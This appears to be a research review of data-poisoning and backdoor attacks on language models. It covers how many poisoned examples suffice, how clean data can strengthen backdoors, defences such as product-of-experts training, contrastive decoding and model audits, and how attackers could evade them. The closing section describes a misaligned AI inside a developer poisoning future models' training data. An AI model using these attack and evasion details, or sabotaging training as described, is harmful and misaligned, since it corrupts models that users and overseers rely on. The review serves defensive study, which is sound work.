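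Judging examples one at a time can also underestimate what a dataset teaches as a whole, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* a poisoning attack whose effect none of 11 data-level defences reliably removed.

### Settling the question for one attack

Researchers could compare a particular attack's poison with a natural feature that is just as rare and as easy to learn. They could plant the attack in one copy of a dataset and, in another, pick out the same number of genuine examples that share such a feature, like the reviews of the well-liked director. They would then train on both copies and record the defender's signal for every example, such as its early loss or the honeypot's ratio. They would have to fix the threshold beforehand, without using the poison.

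If the threshold catches nearly all the poisoned examples and few of the natural ones, the signal distinguishes this attack from an ordinary feature. If it catches both, the defence reacts to any strong feature, and the defender has to decide whether losing some useful features is acceptable. Even if most of the poisoned examples are caught, the rest can preserve the backdoor, so the experiment should end with retraining from several random starts and comparing attack success with that of a model trained on clean data.

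A failure would be harder to interpret, since another signal might still work. To rule out every signal in the data, researchers would have to show that the same dataset could just as easily have arisen without an attacker, as the thirty correctly labeled reviews could have. In that case, a defender would need information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied each example.

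## Whether the number, the share or the contrast of poisoned examples decides their effect

A defender who suspects that a dataset is poisoned could add clean data to dilute the poison. This should work if the harm depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. If it depends on their number, clean data makes little difference, and an attacker who can plant a few hundred examples can attack a dataset of any size. A model might also learn some backdoors only by contrasting poisoned examples with clean ones that lack the trigger, in which case adding clean data would help the attacker.

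The answer also matters for influence scores, because if the same group of examples is harmless in one dataset and creates a backdoor in another, no example in the group has a fixed influence.

### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of number and share using 72 models trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data and ran each combination three times.

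Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor therefore writes gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

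In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poison that makes it switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied how many examples in a batch were poisoned and how often such batches occurred. Attack success again depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. But the attack required more of them when each poisoned batch contained a larger share of poison, perhaps because the model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times.

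Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the amount of poison needed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results:

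$$\text{attack success} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

Here n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. The learning rate mattered much more. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell by a factor of 16.

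The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs with a four-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and neither did 750 examples that made up 49% of the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in the earlier study. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in that earlier study, limits the study's finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

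### Poison that competes with clean data

The share can matter more than the number when the poison has no trigger. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 shifted a model's sentiment as much as 4,000 among 10,000.

The toy models from earlier sections suggest why. In the classifier with one weight per word, clean reviews never lower the weight of "cf", however many there are. But when a model estimates the mean of a list of numbers, every number affects the same parameter. One 11 among ten zeros gives a mean of 1, and so do ten 11s among a hundred zeros. An attack on a model's general attitude resembles estimating a mean, because clean examples teach the model to behave normally on the same kinds of question.

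Poison that lowers the quality of a model's ordinary text also competes with clean data. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly follows a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here ε is the poison rate. The usual smooth theories predict an exponent of a = 2, which means halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the share of poisoned examples alone does not determine the damage. The law is also weak evidence that the share matters rather than the number, because the two rise together when the total amount of training data is fixed.

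### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found poisoned data that has little effect until someone dilutes it. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these answers, which contained only numbers. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" had shown that a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data like this. But this copy never answered ordinary questions in German.

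The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Adding data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues trained another copy on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture. It gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4.0% German answers.

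They also varied the share of poison in a fixed total of 30,000 lists. The rate of German answers was zero when all the lists were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and was zero again when all were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate averaged 36.7% with 30% of lists poisoned and peaked with 35% poisoned, so the peak's exact height and position are uncertain.

The number of poisoned lists still mattered. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 gave 18.0% German answers and 1,500 gave 70.0%. Too much clean data could weaken the effect of a small number of poisoned lists. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, two runs peaked at 10% and 24%, but with 200,000 clean lists they peaked at 0% and 2%. Most batches in those larger runs contained no poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the effect persisted even with 400,000 clean ones.

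Three other experiments had the same pattern without subliminal learning. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour when the trigger is present.

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | The name "Michael" | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | The name "Michael" | Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
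| Answers that cheat on a task | An inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits | A white patch | Other digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the bird experiment, 600 examples gave obsolete names from an 1838 book, and 20,000 clean examples gave names from the same book that people still use. An AI judge counted how often the model then answered general questions as if it lived in the 19th century. The judge was lenient. In a manual check of 220 answers that it had counted from a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, only 55.5% had a coherent persona. Gemma-3-4b-it showed the persona 7.7% of the time with 100 obsolete names and 77.3% with 600. The total number of examples and steps was the same in both cases, so longer training does not explain the increase.

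The cheating experiment used 970 training examples in every run, so the number of steps was constant. With all 970 poisoned, 6.7% of answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. With only a fifth as many poisoned examples (194, plus 776 clean ones), the rate was higher, at 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. Stratified inoculation might also increase misalignment under the inoculation prompt, because it too adds clean examples with other instructions, and its models still misbehaved under that prompt.

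The digit experiment shows most clearly what the model learns. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them 7. The training data also included 2,000 correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network rarely classified a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7, but it misclassified 83.5% of the unpatched digits 0 to 4. It had mostly learned to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 rather than to associate the patch with that label.

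After training with 9,000 added correctly labeled images of 0 to 4, the network classified 60.5% of patched digits from the other classes as 7, which ruled out the first explanation. Every run had 1,500 steps, so the network saw each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38, yet it learned the backdoor better. Adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

### How the model divides a trait between task and trigger

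Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a regression that has two features, the task (such as continuing a list) and the trigger. Let b<sub>task</sub> and b<sub>trig</sub> be the parts of the trait that the model attributes to each. All n<sub>p</sub> poisoned examples contain both features, so they determine only the sum of the two parts. The n<sub>c</sub> clean examples contain the task without the trait. On average, training then minimises

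$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The slope with respect to each part is zero when

$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}) = (a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

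and solving for the trigger's part gives

$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but no list of numbers, so only b<sub>trig</sub> affects the answer. Clarke and colleagues assume that the task is a much stronger feature than a single name, which makes it easier for the model to change its response to the task. For illustration, they set a = 50 and c = 1,500. The table uses these values and q = 1 unless stated otherwise.

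| Training data | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned | 95.8% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 poisoned | 96.7% | 3.2% |
| 5,000 poisoned, 5,000 clean | 18.6% | 62.6% |
| 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | 1.1% | 76.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 unrelated (q = 0) | 95.8% | 3.2% |

With poisoned examples alone, the model favors the task over the trigger as the explanation for the trait by 30 to 1, and adding more poison does not change the ratio. Adding clean lists makes the task a poor explanation, so the model attributes the trait to the trigger instead. The last row matches an experiment in which general instructions replaced the clean lists and the language model gave no German answers.

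Measurements inside two of the models support this explanation. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which an instruction to speak German shifts a model's internal activity. Training only on poisoned lists shifted the activity 100 units in this direction for questions mentioning Michael and 51 units for those mentioning other names, too little to change the model's answers. Training on the mixture shifted it 600 units for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

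The regression does not explain all the results. It predicts that poison alone never works, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without clean data. It also predicts that the effect peaks at a poison rate of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q = 1. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, although the clean and poisoned lists involved almost the same task. The regression also implies that the choice of optimiser should not matter, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor with AdamW and not with plain gradient descent.

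### Reconciling the three results

The same regression can produce all three results under different conditions. When there is plenty of contrasting clean data, the term c/(a + qn<sub>c</sub>) almost vanishes, leaving

$$b_{\text{trig}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p}$$

which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With 5,000 of them, raising the clean data from 100,000 to 10 million examples changes b<sub>trig</sub> only from 76.0% to 76.9%.

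The experiments by Souly and colleagues probably meet this condition. Their poisoned documents contain ordinary text before the trigger, and pretraining data is full of similar text without the trigger. When they fine-tuned Llama, they matched every harmful request that had the trigger and a compliant answer with a harmful request that had no trigger and a refusal. Even the smallest dataset therefore had examples that separated the trigger from the task.

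Without a trigger, the model can attribute the trait only to the task, and the regression gives

$$b_{\text{task}} = \frac{n_p}{n_p + a + q\,n_c}$$

With q = 1, this is 39.6% for 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples, and 39.8% for twice as many of each. The share of poisoned examples decides the result, as it did for the poison that shifted sentiment.

An experiment with risky financial advice also suggests that the trigger determines whether poisoned examples have an effect when mixed with clean data. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of such advice without a trigger, which made 19–25% of its answers misaligned. Adding 30,000 general instructions with harmless answers reduced this to 3–6%, about the same as before the training. When they added a trigger to the poisoned examples and used the same clean data, 49–54% of answers were misaligned if the prompt contained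 the trigger and 3–5% if it didn't. Each range comes from only two runs.

The bad advice also worked without clean data, unlike the number lists. One likely reason is that it shows the behaviour openly, as does the gibberish in the pretraining experiments, whereas the number lists contain no German. But visibility is not the only factor, since the mislabelled digits were openly wrong and still needed contrast to affect other digits.

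The regression has only two features and its constants are not fitted to the experiments, so its agreement with them is suggestive at best. It also predicts gradual changes instead of thresholds like the one between 100 and 250 documents. A direct test would be to fine-tune Llama again without the matching refusals. If contrast matters there too, the backdoor should become weaker or spread to requests without the trigger.

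### Judging examples in isolation

A developer might test a suspicious part of a dataset by training a model on that part alone. For the 5,000 poisoned number lists, this test would find nothing, but mixing them with clean lists would then create the backdoor. Reading the lists one by one would not help either, because they contain only numbers.

Influence is also hard to assign here. Neither the poisoned lists nor the clean lists produce any German answers alone, but together they make 72.0% of answers German. A Shapley calculation with the two groups as players credits each with 36 percentage points, although only one group came from the German-speaking model.

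The effect of adding a single example also depends on how many poisoned and clean examples the data already contains. In the regression, with 5,000 poisoned lists and 1,000 clean ones, adding one more clean list strengthens the backdoor about 23 times as much as adding one more poisoned list. With 5,000 of each, the two effects are almost equal. With 100,000 clean lists, an added poisoned list has about 400 times the effect of an added clean one.

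An accurate influence score could therefore rank clean examples above poisoned ones. Deleting those clean examples would weaken the backdoor but leave the poison in the data, so adding similar clean data later would restore the backdoor. A defender can reduce this risk by scoring examples within the final model's full training mixture and rescoring them whenever that mixture changes.

### Dilution as a defence

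Dilution is most promising against poison without a trigger, provided the clean data covers the same kinds of task. Against a backdoor, clean data can help the attacker by keeping the behaviour hidden when the trigger is absent. Of the models that Pallakonda and colleagues successfully backdoored, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones rarely misbehaved without the trigger. This was true of only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, so a tester could have noticed the problem more easily.

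Clean data can work better if it comes after the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, further training on up to 100,000 clean examples reduced attack success to nearly zero. Clean training also weakened the German backdoor in the pretraining experiment, but slowly. A defender who does not know where the poison is could still save the most trusted data for last. This may not be enough for every kind of poison, since 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the hidden misbehaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found.

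A defender needs fewer examples to weaken the backdoor if those examples directly contradict it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers were enough to reduce the success rate of the language-switching attack to below 30%. The defender would have to know which behaviour to correct, but not what triggers it.

Another option is to divide the training data among several models, as in Levine and Feizi's voting method. Each model then trains on fewer poisoned examples, whereas diluting the data with clean examples leaves their number unchanged. If 250 poisoned documents are just enough for an attack, ten models trained on about 25 each may all fail to learn the backdoor.

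The regression suggests that adding clean examples that contain the trigger would weaken the attack. Each one raises c by 1, so adding 10,000 to the mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists would reduce b<sub>trig</sub> from 76% to 29%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do this deliberately, but varied clean data may already contain a common trigger such as a first name. It probably wouldn't contain a rare string like "cf", which is another reason for attackers to prefer such a string.

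If the trigger is a mark of the data's origin, such as a username or a template, the defender may be able to remove it. In nine versions of the number-list experiment, deleting the names from every example reduced the rate of German answers to zero, even where it had been above 90%. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before combining data from different sources, but they have not tested this as a defence against an unknown trigger.

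## Whether results from small classifiers hold for large language models

Researchers have tested DPoE and NPoE only on classifiers that sort texts of a sentence or two into two to six categories, with 5% to 30% of the training data poisoned. A chatbot writes open-ended text, and the poisoned share of its training data can be much smaller. The 250 documents that gave a 13-billion-parameter model a backdoor made up 0.00016% of its training tokens.

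The number of poisoned examples is similar (345 reviews and 250 documents), so a small model might learn the trigger in both cases. For a defence that picks out suspicious examples, the share of the data that is poisoned matters more. If a detector catches all the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean text, 84% of the reviews it flags in SST-2 are poisoned when the poisoning rate is 5%. When 0.00016% of passages are poisoned, about one in 6,000 flagged passages is poisoned. DPoE's substitute validation set has the same weakness, because its suspected-poisoned part would be almost all clean text.

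Newer papers often keep the older tests. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter model to generate likely triggers, but it protects BERT and tests the usual four kinds of trigger on short texts. *SCOUT* (2025) introduces triggers made of ordinary medical vocabulary and leaves text generation to future work. Fendley and colleagues argue that the field's terms and measures come from classification and do not fully suit models that generate text. For example, an attacker may want answers to contain an insult in any wording, so counting one target label is no longer enough.

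### A product of experts at every token

To apply DPoE to a model that writes text, a defender would combine the two models' predictions at every token. Let p<sub>t</sub>(w) be the main model's probability for token w at position t, and b<sub>t</sub>(w) the trigger-only model's. The combined prediction and the loss on a training text y are

$$\hat p_t(w) = \frac{p_t(w)\, b_t(w)^{\beta}}{\sum_v p_t(v)\, b_t(v)^{\beta}}, \qquad L = -\sum_t \log \hat p_t(y_t)$$

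The difficulty is that a small language model learns grammar and common phrases as well as triggers. Let q<sub>t</sub> be the true distribution of the next token in the training data. The loss is lowest when p̂<sub>t</sub> equals q<sub>t</sub>, which requires

$$p_t(w) \propto \frac{q_t(w)}{b_t(w)^{\beta}}$$

If the small model predicts some ordinary text perfectly and β is 1, the best main model gives every token the same probability on that text. After training, the defender discards the small model, including what it learned about grammar. The table shows a less extreme case with three possible next words.

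| Next word | Training data | Small model | Best main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 60% | 70% | 7% |
| "a" | 39.9% | 29.99% | 11% |
| "zebra" | 0.1% | 0.01% | 82% |

The small model underestimates the probability of "zebra" by a factor of ten, and the main model has to compensate. Without the small model, the main model would then write "zebra" most of the time.

Starting from a pretrained main model would not prevent this. Suppose both models correctly give "the" a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3. Their normalized product gives "the" 0.84, so training lowers the main model's probability for "the" even though it was already correct. Adding the main model's ordinary loss would protect its grammar but also teach it the backdoor. Dividing the small model's probabilities by those it gave before training on the suspect data might help, because only what it learned from that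 data would then shield the main model, but this has not been tested.

The loss is also spread over many harmless tokens. If 5% of answers are poisoned and the attacker's content is one token in an answer of 200, only one training token in 4,000 carries the poison. The small model can reduce its loss more by learning common phrases than by learning the poison. Dilution seems to hinder the attacker too. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data to make models insert a chosen name or sentence when doing a particular task. When the task was to write a long narrative, only 3 of 36 attacks put the content in at least 60% of answers, compared with 50 of 72 for two tasks with shorter answers. Shortening the poisoned narratives made the attacks more successful.

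### Contrastive decoding

Liu and colleagues suggest extending DPoE to text generation along the lines of contrastive decoding. As *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this method compares a preferred model's next-token scores with those of a reference model and lowers the scores of tokens that the reference favours:

$$\mathrm{score}_t(w) = \log p_t(w) - \beta \log b_t(w)$$

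If ordinary training has made p<sub>t</sub> equal to q<sub>t</sub>, this score equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the best main model's distribution above. Contrastive decoding and product-of-experts training therefore have the same target distribution, and both can favour "zebra". *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this problem. Decoders can limit it by excluding words to which the preferred model assigns very low probability.

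No one seems to have published a product of experts that protects a text-generating model while it trains on poisoned data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still applies the method to classifying sentence pairs. The closest method is in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024), by Tong, Xu and colleagues, who include two of DPoE's inventors. It uses contrastive decoding after training. At each token, the reference is whichever of the model's last eight layers makes the prediction that differs most from the final layer's.

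Tong and colleagues poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of a set of conversations so that the model refused to answer when two triggers appeared in separate messages. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three poison rates. The "searched" triggers are strings that an automatic search found effective.

| Model and trigger | No defence | ONION | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare words | 96.4–99.2% | 1.4–1.7% | 10.3–29.6% |
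| Mistral-7B, speakers' names | 85.1–97.6% | 49.8–55.2% | 12.5–31.5% |
| Mistral-7B, searched | 79.5–99.7% | 0.0–11.8% | 0.4–2.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare words | 75.0–99.7% | 6.8–70.8% | 10.7–17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, speakers' names | 62.9–89.7% | 46.1–54.6% | 2.9–7.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, searched | 64.8–85.2% | 26.8–31.1% | 11.3–19.1% |

Contrastive decoding was more consistent than ONION, though ONION did better against rare words in Mistral. Contrastive decoding at first made ordinary answers worse, so Tong and colleagues let the correction fade as the answer gets longer. Their printed formula does not do this, because it divides every token's score by the same fading number, which softmax cancels out. The number affects only which tokens are eligible. If they faded the correction itself at the stated rate, less than 1% of it would remain after five tokens. Such a brief correction is enough to stop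 a refusal that begins with the first word, but an attacker could place a product recommendation in the last sentence, after the correction has faded.

*CleanGen* (2024) compares the suspect model with a second, less capable one. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen replaces the token with the second model's choice. The second model may also contain a backdoor, provided a different attacker planted it. Both methods leave the backdoor in the suspect model's parameters, so it would return if someone ran the model without either method.

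### Absorbing unwanted behaviour in models that write

Two training methods for text-generating models resemble DPoE in other ways. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, train a model twice. The first run learns everything in the data, including the unwanted trait. For each layer, they find the direction in which the weights changed most, described by two vectors u and v of length one. They then discard the first run and train again from the start, removing that direction from every gradient g:

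$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\, v)\, u v^\top$$

This removed all the misaligned answers to unrelated questions from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, while keeping 98% of the gain on the coding task. It reduced misaligned answers about fivefold in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice.

The method assumes that every training example carries the trait and that the trait changes the weights much more than the task does. If only 1% of examples were poisoned, the poison's average effect on the weights would be a hundredth as strong. The largest change would then probably come from the task, and removing it would harm performance on the task while leaving the backdoor in place.

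*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method in which labelled examples of unwanted knowledge change only a set of parameters that the developer later removes. Once this has begun, unlabelled examples of the same knowledge also mostly change those parameters. DPoE relies on this kind of absorption, but a defender would need some known poisoned examples to start it.

### The cost at scale

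Li needed up to four hours on one A100 graphics card to score 1,000 examples with T5-small under six rewrites. At that rate, the 52,000 examples in Alpaca could take almost nine days. A model with eight billion parameters is over a hundred times as large as T5-small. If scoring time grew in proportion to model size, scoring Alpaca could take more than two years on one card.

Much of this computing time probably comes from how Li ran the calculation. At the speed Coalson and colleagues reached with a billion-parameter model on a newer GPU, 52,000 examples of 200 tokens each would take about 1.5 hours, or nine hours for six sets of scores. Scoring a fine-tuning dataset is therefore practical.

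Older defences can be slow too. Tong and colleagues found that cleaning their training data with ONION or BKI would take about six times as long as fine-tuning the model. DPoE adds only a modest amount of training time by comparison, and a defender could feasibly repeat fine-tuning for each setting, but repeating pretraining would cost millions of dollars each time.

### Attackers who know the defence

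Most tests use attacks that existed before the defence, but a real attacker could study a published defence and adapt to it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem for three detectors that inspect finished models. Two search for a string that makes the model give a chosen label, and the third uses statistics of the weights. On a standard benchmark, the detectors detected 69–81% of the models with backdoors.

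Yan and colleagues then planted backdoors in RoBERTa with different amounts of training. By default, they poisoned 3% of the training data and stopped training when the attack succeeded 70% of the time. A gentler version used 0.5% poison and half the default learning rate, and a harsher one used five times the default learning rate for 200 passes over the data. Both versions were harder to detect than the default in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the third method's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

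They explain that the gentler training left the loss at the true trigger at about 5.0, compared with 0.6 by default, so a search might reach the trigger and not flag it. A loss that high is hard to reconcile with a 70% success rate, since the failed attacks would need an average loss of about 15. The tests also cover only one small model and two datasets, and the attacker controls the training, although an attacker who can only poison data can still choose the poison rate.

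An attacker who knew about DPoE would look for a trigger that a small model learns slowly. The two-part trigger used by Tong and colleagues is one candidate. Their training data also included conversations that paired only one part with a normal answer, so the model had to learn the combination. Mistral refused at least 79% of the time when both parts were present and at most 11% of the time when only one was. A shallow model might learn to recognise each part but not the combination. No one seems to have tried this attack against DPoE.

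*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports that poisoned examples can work even if their answers look harmless, so screening the answers in a dataset is also unreliable.

Researchers also need to test defences against types of trigger their designers did not prepare for. For example, they could prepare NPoE for triggers made of words, sentences and grammatical forms, then attack it with a writing style as the trigger. They could also give a separate team the finished defence and time to break it, then report that team's most successful attack.

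### Checking suppliers and finished models

Some people argue that defenders should rely less on the training procedure and more on records of where data came from and on audits of the finished model. Records help when poison can't be detected from the text itself, as with the thirty correctly labeled reviews of one director. A developer that catches a supplier planting one bad example can remove everything from that supplier, including examples that no score would flag. But much web text has no known author, and an honest supplier can pass on poison without knowing it.

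The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports Anthropic's view that defenders have an advantage against poisoning because they can check both the dataset and the trained model again. *Localize-and-Detect* audits a model without needing access to its training data. It looks for poison that affects a whole task, such as poison that makes a model mention Guatemala whenever it writes verse. The auditor can query both the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from.

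The audit begins with 141 candidate tasks. For each, it compares the two models' next-token probabilities, p and p′, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(p, p') = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + p')$$

The audit keeps the three tasks with the largest average difference. It then samples answers on those tasks and looks for words or phrases that occur in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers and in none of the base model's. The table shows how often the audit identified the right task. Most of the models were trained on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

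| Test | Poisoned models | Right task named |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 108 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks only | 53 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 108 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reworded instructions | 108 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, clean data from 40 or 100 tasks | 12 | At most 2 |

The audit wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Without the comparison with the base model, the second stage flagged 28 of those 30 models on at least one task.

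Sun and colleagues call an attack successful if its content appears in at least 60% of answers. The audit uses the same threshold, so its figure for successful attacks is less impressive than it looks. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to recommend a product might be content if it did so in 40% of answers, and the audit identified 11 of the 55 weaker attacks.

The audit also depends on the list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit declared 100 of 108 poisoned models clean. When the clean data came from more tasks, ordinary fine-tuning changed other tasks more than the poison changed the poisoned task. Checking ten tasks instead of three restored the number of correct reports to 8 out of 12, the same as with 20 tasks. This required generating about three times as many answers.

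Attackers can also adapt to this audit. Twelve attacks that varied the wording of their content became weaker, and the audit detected the two that still succeeded. But an attack that rotated among five names for the same thing stayed above 60% overall, and the audit missed it because no single name appeared often enough.

An audit for one kind of poison may miss another. Sun and colleagues ran an existing method that reconstructs triggers, and it flagged none of 18 models with poisoned tasks. Their own audit would probably miss a backdoor triggered by the word "cf", unless the test prompts contained it. It could also miss poison from pretraining, because the base model would produce the same content.

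Supporters of training-time defences can reply that audits and records complement them. An audit can show that a model favours a certain name, but someone still has to repair the model. The audit's result could help by identifying a behaviour to trace with influence scores. However, a training-time defence can also interfere with an audit. If it lowered an attack's success from 90% to 50%, the attack would still do harm but might fall below the audit's threshold.

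### What developers disclose

Public documents from 2026 give few details of how leading developers defend their training data against poison. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* states that the company removed some details from the public version, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. In one public example, Google limited the influence of each training example while pretraining VaultGemma, but its purpose was to protect privacy.

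In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists "Poisoning the training data of future models" among the ways its AI systems could cause serious harm. The poisoner would be a misaligned model working inside the company, meaning one with aims that its developer did not intend. Such a model might write both clean and poisoned examples, and so control the contrast between the two that some backdoors need. If it also had access to the company's code, it could find defences that the company had kept out of public documents.
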